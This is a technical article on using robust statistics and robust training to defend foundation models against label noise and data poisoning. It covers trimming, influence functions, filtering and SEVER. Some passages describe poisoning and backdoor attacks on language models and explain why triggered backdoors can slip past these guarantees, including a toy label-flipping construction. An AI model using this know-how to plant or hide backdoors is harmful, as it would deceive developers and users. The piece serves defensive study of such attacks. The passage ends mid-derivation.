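# Robust statistics as a defense against bad training data in foundation models

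## Bad training data and the basic tools of robust statistics

Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that limits how far a few bad data points can move an estimate. In 1960, John Tukey pointed out that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to small departures from their assumptions. Peter Huber supplied a mathematical theory in 1964 in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, reprinted as Huber (1992). In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), Frank Hampel, who developed much of the rest of the theory, credited Huber's paper with founding the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

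Machine learning has a similar problem on a larger scale. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad collection of data and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. Much of the data comes from people the developer does not know. Some of it is wrong by accident, and some may be wrong on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can manipulate the internet data that large models learn from, and that organizations become more exposed as they build on models trained by others. Whether the old statistical tools can help depends on how a bad example affects a model during training.

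### Training as averaging

A neural network has parameters, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For each training example z, a loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on that example. Training lowers the average loss step by step. At each step the training program takes a batch of B examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small distance a the opposite way:

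θ_new = θ − a · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Every example in a batch of size B, correct or not, gets a weight of 1/B in the training step, so one example with a very large gradient can outweigh all the others combined.

In the simplest case, a single parameter θ predicts a number x, with the loss (x − θ)²/2. The gradient is θ − x, so each example pulls θ toward itself with a force equal to its distance from θ. Training settles at the mean, where these pulls cancel. Suppose the data consists of nine values of 10 and one of 1,000. The mean is 109, which is not close to any of the ten values. At 109, each of the nine small values pulls θ down with a force of 99, and their total of 891 balances the upward pull of the large value. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls mean estimation a building block of gradient descent and observes that an adversary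 who controls one data point can move the mean as far as they like.

### Kinds of bad data

Label noise means labels that are wrong by mistake. For example, an annotator might label a photograph of a husky as a wolf, or pick the worse of two answers after a long shift. Averaging partly cancels random mistakes, but not systematic ones, such as those of an annotator who takes every husky for a wolf.

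In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants or alters training data to change the model. The crudest attacks aim to make the model worse for everyone, and NIST classes these as availability attacks. In an early example from 2008, researchers showed that spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail could teach a spam filter to reject legitimate mail. An attacker can also flip labels, though this may require changing a large share of the training set. Such attacks lower accuracy on ordinary tests, so a developer who tests the model will usually notice the damage.

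Narrower attacks are harder to notice. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker has picked. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, which taught a classifier to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's class. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes label flipping, which lowers overall performance, from backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

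In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how well a backdoor can be hidden. They trained language models from scratch on a corpus that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. Under one type of trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. This percentage is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model shows the planted behavior. On general benchmarks after pretraining, poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a developer who checked only the average would not have noticed a problem.

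### Where untrusted data enters

A language model usually goes through several stages of training, each with its own suppliers of data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Hu and colleagues study an attacker who can add documents to the pretraining corpus but has no access to the model, the clean data or the later stages.

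Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organizations typically gather this data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and have trouble vetting it. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, treat data for the later stages as usually private and safe. Each description fits some developers, since a large laboratory that commissions its own examples runs a different risk from a small company that downloads a public instruction set.

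Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the one a rater preferred marked in each pair. Training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. A wrong label swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Some label noise is unavoidable even among honest raters, because reasonable people disagree about which answer is better. A dishonest rater can poison the data by swapping pairs on purpose.

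### Models of contamination

To prove anything about bad data, a statistician has to fix what the bad data may look like. In Huber's contamination model, every data point comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of good data, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of the data that is bad. The statistician knows neither Q nor which points came from it. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the mean of P plus ε times the mean of Q, so however small ε is, a Q with an extreme enough mean can shift the mixture's mean by any amount. If every good value is 10, every bad value is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the mixture has a mean of 109.

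*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers a stronger adversary. All n points are first drawn from P. The adversary then inspects them and replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. Unlike the adversary in Huber's model, this one sees the sample before acting and can delete good points as well as add bad ones.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that, for several kinds of contamination, adversaries who see the data are formally equivalent to those who do not. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise finds the two kinds of adversary essentially equally strong when the task is to decide which of two distributions produced the data. Deleting data can be especially harmful when only a few examples carry the information. Diakonikolas and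 Kane give an extreme case, a distribution in which one value, the mean, has probability ε and every other value has probability zero. With clean data, a statistician can find the mean by waiting until a value occurs twice. An adversary who deletes every occurrence of that value removes all information about the mean.

Poisoned web pages resemble Huber's model, since the attacker adds text but cannot change anyone else's. A dishonest data supplier, or a rater who can overwrite labels, is closer to the stronger model. Neither model requires malice. Kamath lists both poisoning and a curator's honest errors as sources of contamination, and label noise fits into Huber's formula with Q as the distribution of mislabeled examples. Because Q is arbitrary, a guarantee that holds in Huber's model covers both accidents and attacks.

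### M-estimators

An M-estimator is an estimate found by minimizing a sum of per-example losses. To estimate the center of a set of numbers, one picks a loss function ρ and looks for the θ that makes Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ) smallest. With ψ for the derivative of ρ, a smooth loss has its minimum at a point where

Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0

The function ψ gives the pull of each example in terms of its residual r = x − θ, the gap between the data point and the estimate. For squared loss, ψ(r) = r, so the pull grows without limit, as in the example above. Training a neural network is also M-estimation, with far more parameters and a less well-defined minimum, so the shape of ψ matters there too.

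Four losses cover most of the classical theory. The table lists each loss, its pull, and its estimate from a sample of nine 10s and one 1,000. abs(r) is the absolute value of r.

| Loss | ρ(r) | ψ(r) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | 109 (the mean) |
| Absolute | abs(r) | the sign of r, +1 or −1 | 10 (the median) |
| Huber, cutoff k | r²/2 if abs(r) ≤ k; k·abs(r) − k²/2 beyond | r if abs(r) ≤ k; +k or −k beyond | about 10.17 with k = 1.5 |
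| Tukey's biweight, cutoff c | (c²/6)·[1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] if abs(r) ≤ c; c²/6 beyond | r·(1 − r²/c²)² if abs(r) ≤ c; 0 beyond | 10 with c = 4.685 |

In the Huber estimate, the value 1,000 lies far beyond the cutoff, so it pulls the estimate up with a force of exactly 1.5. The nine good values lie within the cutoff and pull it down with a force of 9(θ − 10). The two forces balance at θ = 10 + 1.5/9, or about 10.17. The result is also a weighted average in which each point has weight ψ(r)/r. The good values keep a weight of 1, while the outlier is down-weighted, as this effect is usually called, to about 0.0015. The 1,000 would get the same weight if it were a correct reading of something rare.

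Huber described these estimators as intermediaries between the mean and the median. A very large k gives the mean, and as k shrinks to zero the estimate approaches the median. The right value in between depends on how much contamination one expects. Po-Ling Loh's lecture notes, *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), set out Huber's result for good data that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and symmetric contamination. The k that keeps the worst-case variance of the estimate lowest solves

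2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(−k) is the probability of a value below −k. For ε of 5% the solution is a cutoff of about 1.4, and for 10% about 1.14. The cutoff of 1.5 in the example suits a contamination fraction of a little under 4%. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) uses the customary constants, 1.345 for Huber's loss and 4.685 for Tukey's. All of them count in units of the normal spread of the good data. In practice that spread is unknown and needs a robust estimate of its own.

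### Influence

Hampel asked what a single additional point does to an estimate. Let T(F) be the estimate for a data distribution F, and let Δₓ be a distribution with all its weight on the point x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves when a tiny amount of data arrives at x:

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

The expression in the first inner bracket is Huber's mixture with Q concentrated at one point and the contamination fraction going to zero. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the resulting influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For the mean, it is x minus the mean, which is unbounded. For an M-estimator, it is ψ(x − T(F)) divided by a constant, the average slope of ψ over the data, so the choice of loss function determines the influence function.

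An estimate has bounded influence if no single example can move it by more than a fixed amount. Absolute and Huber losses have this property. If the outlier in the example grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the mean jumps from 109 to 100,009, while the Huber estimate stays at 10.17. Tukey's biweight is also redescending, which means that an example's influence falls back to zero as the example becomes more extreme. The outlier is beyond the cutoff and has no influence, so the biweight estimate is exactly 10.

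A redescending loss can reject an outlier completely, but gradient descent on it can stop in the wrong place. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes that such a loss is never convex. With the ten numbers, a search that starts at the mean, 109, never moves, because all ten points are more than 4.685 away and have no influence. A search that starts at 1,000 stays there, because only the outlier has any influence. Redescending estimators therefore need a robust starting point, such as the median, which is 10 here.

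All of this protection is against extreme values. If the odd value among the ten is 12 instead of 1,000, the mean is 10.2, the Huber estimate is still 10.17 and the Tukey estimate is about 10.15. An attacker who keeps bad data close to the good data limits how far it can shift the estimate, but the shift is nearly as large as it would be under squared loss.

### Breakdown and trimming

The influence function describes the effect of very small contamination. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) credits Hampel with the version for unlimited data, and Donoho and Huber with the proof that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any location estimate that shifts along with its data. Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* instead defines the breakdown point as the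 largest fraction that cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far. The two definitions differ by a single data point, and in large samples both give 0 for the mean and one half for the median.

*The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) compares robustness to the stability of a bridge, where small disturbances should have small effects. In this comparison, the influence function measures the effect of the smallest disturbances, and the breakdown point is the load at which the bridge collapses.

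Trimming is the most direct way to raise the breakdown point. A 10% trimmed mean discards the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the values and averages the rest. The next table starts with ten values of 10 and shows the effect of replacing more and more of them with 1,000.

| Bad values | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Huber, k = 1.5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 10 | 10.17 | 10 |
| 2 | 208 | 133.75 | 10.38 | 10 |
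| 3 | 307 | 257.5 | 10.64 | 10 |
| 4 | 406 | 381.25 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 505 | 505 | anything from 11.5 to 998.5 | 505 |

The trimmed mean stays accurate until the bad values outnumber the values it trims, and then it fails abruptly. The Huber estimate's error grows gradually until half the values are bad.

A breakdown point of one half does not rule out that drift, because it concerns only unlimited error. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) ask how many observations must change to move an estimate by a given amount. With ten clean values of 10, changing one value can shift the mean by at least 1, while the same shift takes four bad values for the Huber estimate and five for the median. Three bad values can shift the Huber estimate by one half. This count is closer to what a developer wants to know, since a model can be useless or dangerous long before its parameters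 grow without limit.

A trimmed loss applies the same idea to training. The program computes the loss of every example, leaves out the examples with the highest losses, fits the model to the rest, and repeats. With the ten values in the example, a fit to all of them gives 109. The value 1,000 then has by far the highest loss, and a fit without it gives 10. NIST lists trimmed losses among the defenses against availability attacks. For backdoors, it lists other methods, including detecting outliers in a model's internal features.

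Cleaning the data first and then using ordinary methods can fail. According to Loh's notes, outliers can be hard to recognize without an estimate that is already somewhat robust, and several of them can mask one another. A single outlier can also mask itself. In the ten numbers, the standard deviation is about 313, so the value 1,000 lies only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the common rule of rejecting anything beyond three would keep it. Making the outlier larger does not help, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. Outliers are even harder to find in data with many dimensions, and efficient estimators for that case date only from 2016.

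### The pull of an example under cross-entropy

Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss rather than squared loss. The network gives each possible answer (a class or a next token) a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p₁, …, p_K that sum to 1. If the training label is y, the loss is −log p_y. This loss has no upper limit. It is about 13.8 when the model gives the label a probability of one in a million, and higher when the probability is lower.

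The gradient is much tamer. With respect to the logits it is the vector p − y, where y now stands for the list that has a 1 at the labeled answer and 0 everywhere else. Its squared length is

(1 − p_y)² + the sum of pⱼ² over all the other answers

The probabilities of the other answers add up to 1 − p_y, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p_y)². The length is therefore at most √2·(1 − p_y), which never exceeds √2. It approaches √2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and the label is a different one.

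In classical statistical terms, cross-entropy already has bounded influence at the logits. With two classes, a label to which the model gives a probability of one half produces a gradient of length 0.71. The length is 1.40 at a probability of 1% and 1.41 at one in a million. The gradient levels off, as it does with Huber's loss, but does not fall back toward zero. A label that contradicts everything else the model has learned therefore keeps producing a gradient of nearly the maximum length for as long as the model gives that label a very low probability. Researchers have built classifier losses that reduce this effect, but they make it somewhat harder for the model to learn.

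By the same formula, once a model has learned a wrong label, p_y is close to 1, and both the loss and the gradient are close to zero. This cannot happen in the ten-number example, because one parameter has to fit all ten values and the outlier stays far from the estimate. A network with billions of parameters can fit the good examples and the bad one together. Once it has, a rule that drops examples with high losses will miss the bad one.

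The bound also applies only to the gradient with respect to the logits, whereas training changes the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is p − y multiplied by a matrix of derivatives that measure how strongly each parameter affects each logit. In the last layer, the logits are a weight matrix times a vector h, the network's internal representation of the input. The length of the gradient for that matrix equals the length of p − y times the length of h, so an input with a long h has a large effect even if its error at the logits is modest. Many modern networks normalize h, which limits its length but does not bound the derivatives in the layers below.

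Linear regression has the same weakness. Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* expresses a data point's influence as the product of two factors, one for its residual and one for how unusual its inputs are. A bounded ψ caps only the residual factor, so a point with extreme inputs can still move the fit without limit. The classical remedy adds a second weight that shrinks as the inputs become more extreme. For a neural network, the closest counterpart is per-example clipping, which caps the length of each example's gradient before averaging and so limits both factors together.

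## What can be proved about learning from contaminated data

Bounded losses and per-example clipping limit how much one example can affect one training step. It is harder to prove that a whole training procedure ends near the right answer when a fraction ε of its data is bad. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved this for some models, and they have also proved that no method can remove all of the error.

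### The error that no method can remove

Suppose the good data follows one of two normal distributions, P₁ or P₂, which both have variance 1 but have slightly different means. An adversary adds bad points until they make up a fraction ε of the data. Lai, Rao and Vempala show in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) how the adversary can make the two cases look identical.

The proof uses the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Choose the means so that this distance is ε/(1 − ε). If the good data comes from P₁, the adversary adds points only where P₂ has the higher density, in proportion to the difference. If the good data comes from P₂, the adversary does the reverse. With p₁ and p₂ for the two densities, the contaminated data has the same density in both cases:

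(1 − ε) · max(p₁(x), p₂(x))

A statistician who sees only this data cannot tell which mean is right, even with more of it. With ε = 0.01, the two means are about 0.025 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.012 in one of the two cases. For normal data with standard deviation σ, the unavoidable error is a constant times εσ.

The less the statistician can assume about the good data, the larger this error becomes. Suppose the only assumption is that the variance is at most σ². One clean distribution that satisfies this is always 0. Another is 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε, so its mean is σ√ε. An adversary can turn the first into the second by adding a fraction ε of bad points at σ/√ε. The best possible error is therefore of order σ√ε. Lai and colleagues use a similar pair of distributions for the intermediate assumption of bounded fourth moments, which limits how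 often very large values occur.

| Assumption about the good data | Unavoidable error, up to a constant | With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | εσ | 0.01 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4)·σ | 0.03 |
| Bounded variance | √ε·σ | 0.1 |

The √ε limit also holds for more complicated learning problems. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) proves it for Q-learning, a method that learns from rewards how valuable each action is. An adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the rewards, and the uncorrupted rewards need only have finite variance.

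### What dimension does

These limits do not grow with the number of coordinates d, but the error of the obvious estimators does. For example, if the median of each coordinate is taken separately, each median is off by about ε, and the d errors together form a vector of length about ε√d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the error is about 1, whereas the best methods achieve about 0.01, up to logarithmic factors.

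A simple attack produces an error of this size. If the good data have mean 0 and independent normal coordinates with variance 1, a typical good point lies √d = 100 from the mean. The adversary puts every bad point at (1, 1, …, 1), which is also 100 from the mean. The bad points lie above the median in every coordinate and push it up by about 0.0127, so the vector of medians is off by about 1.27. The ordinary mean moves by 1. Discarding distant points does not help, because the bad points are no farther out than the good ones.

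Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) review other natural estimators in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, can also err by order ε√d. The Tukey median, another generalization of the median to many dimensions, achieves the best possible order of error, but the fastest known algorithms for it take time exponential in d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a conflict between robustness and efficient computation that does not exist in one dimension. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues and Lai and colleagues independently found ways to avoid this conflict.

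### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

The bad points at (1, 1, …, 1) look ordinary in every coordinate and have an ordinary length, but they all lie in the same direction. Along that direction, the good points spread around 0 with a variance of 1, while every bad point sits at 100. The whole dataset therefore has a variance of about 100 in that direction and about 1 in any direction perpendicular to it.

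Any attack that moves the mean far also increases the variance in the direction of the shift. To shift the mean by a distance s, a fraction ε of the points must lie on average s/ε away in that direction, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. An analyst who finds no direction with excess variance can therefore trust the mean.

The filter algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues puts this into practice. For good data that is normal with a variance of 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

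1. Discard any points that are much farther from the rest than √d.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most of order ε·log(1/ε), return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many points as a normal distribution would put there, and remove them.
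5. Go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops at step 3, the excess variance is too small for the bad points to have shifted the mean by more than about ε·√log(1/ε). When it reaches step 4, the good data accounts for only a small part of the points beyond the cutoff, so each round provably removes more bad points than good ones. In the worst case the algorithm needs about d rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The example needs only one, because the rule in step 4 allows a cutoff of about 7 and all the bad points lie 99 away from the contaminated mean.

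The theorem assumes that the good data is normal with a known covariance matrix, that the algorithm receives ε as an input, and that the number of points n is of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. It covers the stronger adversary, who sees the sample first. The algorithm's estimate then has an error of order ε·√log(1/ε), with probability as close to 1 as desired. For ε = 0.01, that expression is about 0.02 in any number of dimensions. To get bad points past the filter, an attacker has to keep them within a few standard deviations of the mean in every direction, so they can shift the estimate by only a few times ε.

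Estimating the mean to within about ε takes about d/ε² points even without an adversary, because the mean of n clean points has an error of about √(d/n). With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10⁸ points.

Lai and colleagues use the covariance matrix differently. They point out that a large variance in one direction doesn't always mean the mean has shifted that way, since a few bad points far out on opposite sides can increase the variance without moving the mean. Their algorithm first removes distant points or gives them less weight. It then divides the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The algorithm uses the ordinary mean in the low-variance half, because the bad points cannot have shifted it by much. It repeats the procedure in the other half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median if the good data is normal. For 10,000 dimensions this takes about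 13 halvings. The error for normal data with equal variances is of order ε·√log d, slightly worse than the filter's, but a version of the method also works for data with bounded fourth moments. Lai and colleagues report that their program handles 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

### Robust gradient descent

Gradient descent averages gradients at every step, and a robust mean can replace that average. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues apply the estimator of Lai and colleagues to the gradients at the current parameters θ, using a fresh batch at each step.

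Their main theorem assumes that the average loss over the good data is strongly convex and smooth. This means that its graph curves upward in every direction, with a curvature of at least some τ_low > 0 and at most τ_high, so it has a single lowest point θ\*. It also assumes that the error of the robust gradient is at most α times the distance from θ to θ\*, plus a constant β, with α smaller than τ_low. With a suitable step size, the distance to θ\* after t steps is then at most

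κᵗ · (the starting distance) + β/(1 − κ)

for a number κ below 1 that depends on the two curvatures and on α. The first term shrinks geometrically and the second is a floor. If the curvatures are 1 and 3 and α is 0.2, then κ is 0.6. Ten steps reduce the first term to 0.6% of the starting distance, and the floor is 2.5β.

The size of the floor depends on how well the program can estimate a gradient. For gradients with bounded fourth moments and unlimited data, Prasad and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(ε·log d) times the standard deviation of the gradients in their most variable direction. Limited data adds terms to the bound that fall below √ε only when each batch holds about d²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

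For linear regression, the theorem also requires the contaminated fraction ε to be below a constant times τ_low²/(τ_high²·log d), even with unlimited data. Here τ_low and τ_high are the smallest and largest curvatures, and d is the number of parameters. A model whose largest curvature is ten times its smallest can tolerate only a hundredth as much contamination as one with equal curvatures. In simulations by Prasad and colleagues, training never moved from its starting point when there was too much contamination.

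*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) states the underlying principle more generally. If deleting any small fraction of the good data barely changes the average gradient, and this holds at every setting of the parameters, a learner can limit its loss on the good data despite contamination, though not necessarily with the smallest possible error. The condition has to cover every setting because nobody knows in advance which ones training will reach.

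### SEVER

A robust mean at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, compute one only when training has finished. Their algorithm, SEVER, can wrap around any ordinary training program:

1. Train on all the examples in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each example at the final parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
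4. If the total score is small enough, return the model. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and train again.

A small regression shows what the scores detect. The model predicts y = θx. Nine good examples have x = 1 and y = 1, so the right value of θ is 1. One bad example has x = 100 and y = 0. Least squares gives θ = 9/10,009, or about 0.0009, because the bad example's extreme input gives it high leverage. At that θ, each good example has a gradient of about −1.0 and the bad one has a gradient of about +9.0, so the ten gradients sum to zero and training stops. The scores are about 1 for each good example and 81 for the bad one. SEVER always removes the example with the highest score, and the random threshold has about a 1% chance of being low enough to remove the good ones too. If the good examples remain, the next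 round of training gives θ = 1.

The random threshold makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the total score is large, the bad examples account for at least half of it, so on average each round removes at least as many bad examples as good ones. SEVER can still remove a considerable amount of data, because the proof guarantees only that, with probability 9/10, it removes no more than a fraction 11ε of the data, which is 11% when ε is 1%.

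The theorem has two conditions on the good examples, which must hold at every parameter setting in the allowed region. The variance of their gradients must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient must be within σ√ε of the average over the whole distribution of good data. The loss must also be bounded below, and the ordinary training program must find a point where the training loss is almost flat, meaning that no small change within the allowed region would lower it much. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the true loss on good data is also almost flat, with a slope that exceeds the training program's tolerance by at most order σ√ε.

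This result does not depend on d and does not require convexity. If the loss is convex, a point where it is nearly flat also nearly minimizes it. The loss at that point is within order σ√ε·r of the minimum over a region of radius r, ignoring the tolerance of the training program. If the loss is strongly convex, the gap is of order εσ² divided by the curvature.

The number of examples needed still depends on the dimension d. Diakonikolas and colleagues show in the SEVER paper that the two conditions hold with high probability once n is of order (d/ε)·(L²/σ²), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the most that any one example's gradient can differ from the average. The factor d/ε is smaller than the filter's d/ε² because SEVER is designed only for an error of order √ε. But if gradients vary equally in all d directions, a typical one differs from the average by about σ√d, so L²/σ² is at least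 about d and the requirement grows to at least about d²/ε.

### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

Trimming is simpler because it needs only the losses. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) presents a general algorithm for training with a trimmed loss. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, and each round selects a fixed fraction of the examples and then updates the model on them. The initial model can come from ordinary training on all the data.

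If each update finds the best fit to the selected examples, the trimmed loss (the total loss on those examples) never rises, because neither refitting the model nor re-selecting the examples with the lowest losses can increase it. Since there are finitely many ways to select the examples, the trimmed loss eventually stops falling. This holds for any data, but the loss may not settle at its lowest possible value.

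In the regression above, the algorithm starts at θ = 0.0009 and never reaches the right answer, θ = 1 with the bad example left out, even though the trimmed loss there is exactly zero. At the start, the squared error is close to 1 for each good example but only 0.008 for the bad one, because the line passes very near it. The algorithm keeps the nine examples with the lowest loss, so it drops a good one. The new fit is θ = 0.0008, the bad example again has the lowest loss, and nothing changes in later rounds.

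Any guarantee for this algorithm therefore has to assume limits on the bad data or the starting point. Random wrong labels on ordinary inputs are much easier to handle than inputs an attacker has chosen for their leverage. In their SEVER experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that groups of coordinated outliers often have lower losses than the good data once the model has fitted them.

### The assumptions in a large model

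The guarantee for robust gradient descent requires a convex loss with a single lowest point, so it does not apply to deep networks, whose losses have many low points and flat places. Even for logistic regression, the simplest model with a cross-entropy loss, Prasad and colleagues have to confine the parameters to a bounded region, because the curvature of the loss falls toward zero as the parameters grow.

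SEVER's theorem also applies when the loss function is not convex, but it then guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the model at that point may be good or poor.

The condition on the average gradient is also doubtful for a network that can memorize its training data. Once the network fits every training example, good or bad, their gradients are close to zero, while the average gradient on new data from the same source may not be. SEVER then gives the bad examples low scores and keeps them, as would a rule that removes examples with high losses. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes for several passes over a small dataset than when a model sees most of its training text only once.

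The assumption that the gradients have finite variance holds if the parameters stay in a bounded region and the network is smooth. But the resulting bound may be too loose to use. With ε = 0.01, the error in the average gradient is of order 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation in the worst direction. If σ is ten times the length of the true average gradient, the error can be as large as that gradient. In the SEVER paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often produces gradients that vary greatly in a few directions and only slightly in many others, and they would like a version of the algorithm that takes advantage of this.

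Foundation model training most clearly fails to meet the sample size requirement. For a language model with 4 billion parameters (d) and a contamination fraction of 0.1% (ε), estimating a single average gradient to within about ε would take d/ε², or 4 × 10¹⁵, examples. Training corpora contain trillions of tokens, about a thousandth of that number even if every token counted as a separate example, and a single batch is far smaller.

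The parameter count d may overstate how much data is needed. For clean data, Lai and colleagues use a bound in which the number of examples depends on the ratio of the data's total spread to its spread in the widest direction. If gradients vary mainly in a few hundred directions, this ratio can be in the hundreds even when d is in the billions. A robust method might then need far less data, but the requirement in SEVER's theorem still depends on the full parameter count. Theory can also require more data than is needed in practice. In the SEVER experiments, the spam classifier had 5,116 inputs and only 4,137 training emails.

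The need to know ε is less of an obstacle in principle. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2016 that one can run the filter with several guesses for ε and choose among the resulting estimates using additional data, even if that data is also contaminated. Prasad and colleagues use a similar selection method because the usual criterion for choosing a setting, average loss on held-out data, is sensitive to outliers. For a large model, each guess requires another training run. Doubling the guess from 0.1% up to about 50% takes ten runs, and SEVER also retrains the model each time it removes examples.

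Memory is also a practical limit. At two bytes per number, the gradient of one example in a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, and a million such gradients take up 8 petabytes. A program can find the direction of largest variation without storing them all, but it then has to go through the data repeatedly.

The proofs come closest to current practice when a developer keeps a large network fixed and trains only a small classifier on its internal features. Logistic regression on 4,096 features, for example, is convex and has only about 4,000 parameters. For this case, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in the SEVER paper that order d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the features have bounded variance and do not crowd around any one plane. Here d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of contaminated examples. With ε = 0.01, that is about 410,000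 examples, which many developers could collect.

Even so, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is within order ε^(1/4) of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 0.32 for ε = 0.01, while a classifier that guesses between two classes at random has a loss of 0.69. The features must also be trustworthy. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest learning them from data that is free of outliers, but a developer who takes them from a model trained on the open web has no assurance that its training data was free of outliers.

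## Why the proofs do not cover triggers and rare data

The guarantees for robust gradient descent and SEVER limit the error in the average gradient or the average loss on good data. A backdoor can leave both averages nearly unchanged because it acts only on inputs that almost never appear in good data. The guarantees also become much weaker when the good data contains extreme values, because limiting the influence of extreme examples then discards correct information.

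### A backdoor within the permitted error

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model by adding 250 documents to its pretraining data. The documents held about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, so ε is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00016%, if each token counts as one example.

For this ε, SEVER permits an error of order σ√ε in the slope of the loss, or about 0.0013σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the good gradients in their most variable direction. The poison contributes ε times the average gradient of a poisoned example. If that average gradient has a length of 10σ, the contribution is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵σ, about 80 times smaller than the permitted error. Ignoring constants, its length would have to be about 790σ for the contribution to reach the limit.

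If the gradients followed a normal distribution, the limit would be stricter, of order ε·√log(1/ε)·σ, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶σ. Poisoned gradients of three or four times σ would still fit within it. The theorems therefore do not rule out a backdoor surviving robust training, though this does not prove that any particular backdoor would.

A tighter limit on the average clean loss would not rule out backdoors. Suppose a trigger appears in one clean document in a billion, and the backdoor raises the loss on that document by 10. The average clean loss then rises by only 10⁻⁸. If the trigger never appears in clean data, a model can have the lowest possible clean loss and still produce the attacker's output whenever the trigger appears.

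### Directions in which clean data barely varies

Such a small pull can be enough to plant a backdoor if the clean data does not pull the other way. Consider a linear model whose ordinary inputs already give every clean example the correct score, +1 or −1. It has one more input, x₂, which in clean data has mean 0, variance s² and no relation to the label. The attacker takes examples with a score of −1, sets x₂ to α and changes their labels to +1. Under squared loss, with the other weights held fixed, training chooses the weight w on x₂ that minimizes

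(1 − ε)·s²w²/2 + ε·(2 − αw)²/2

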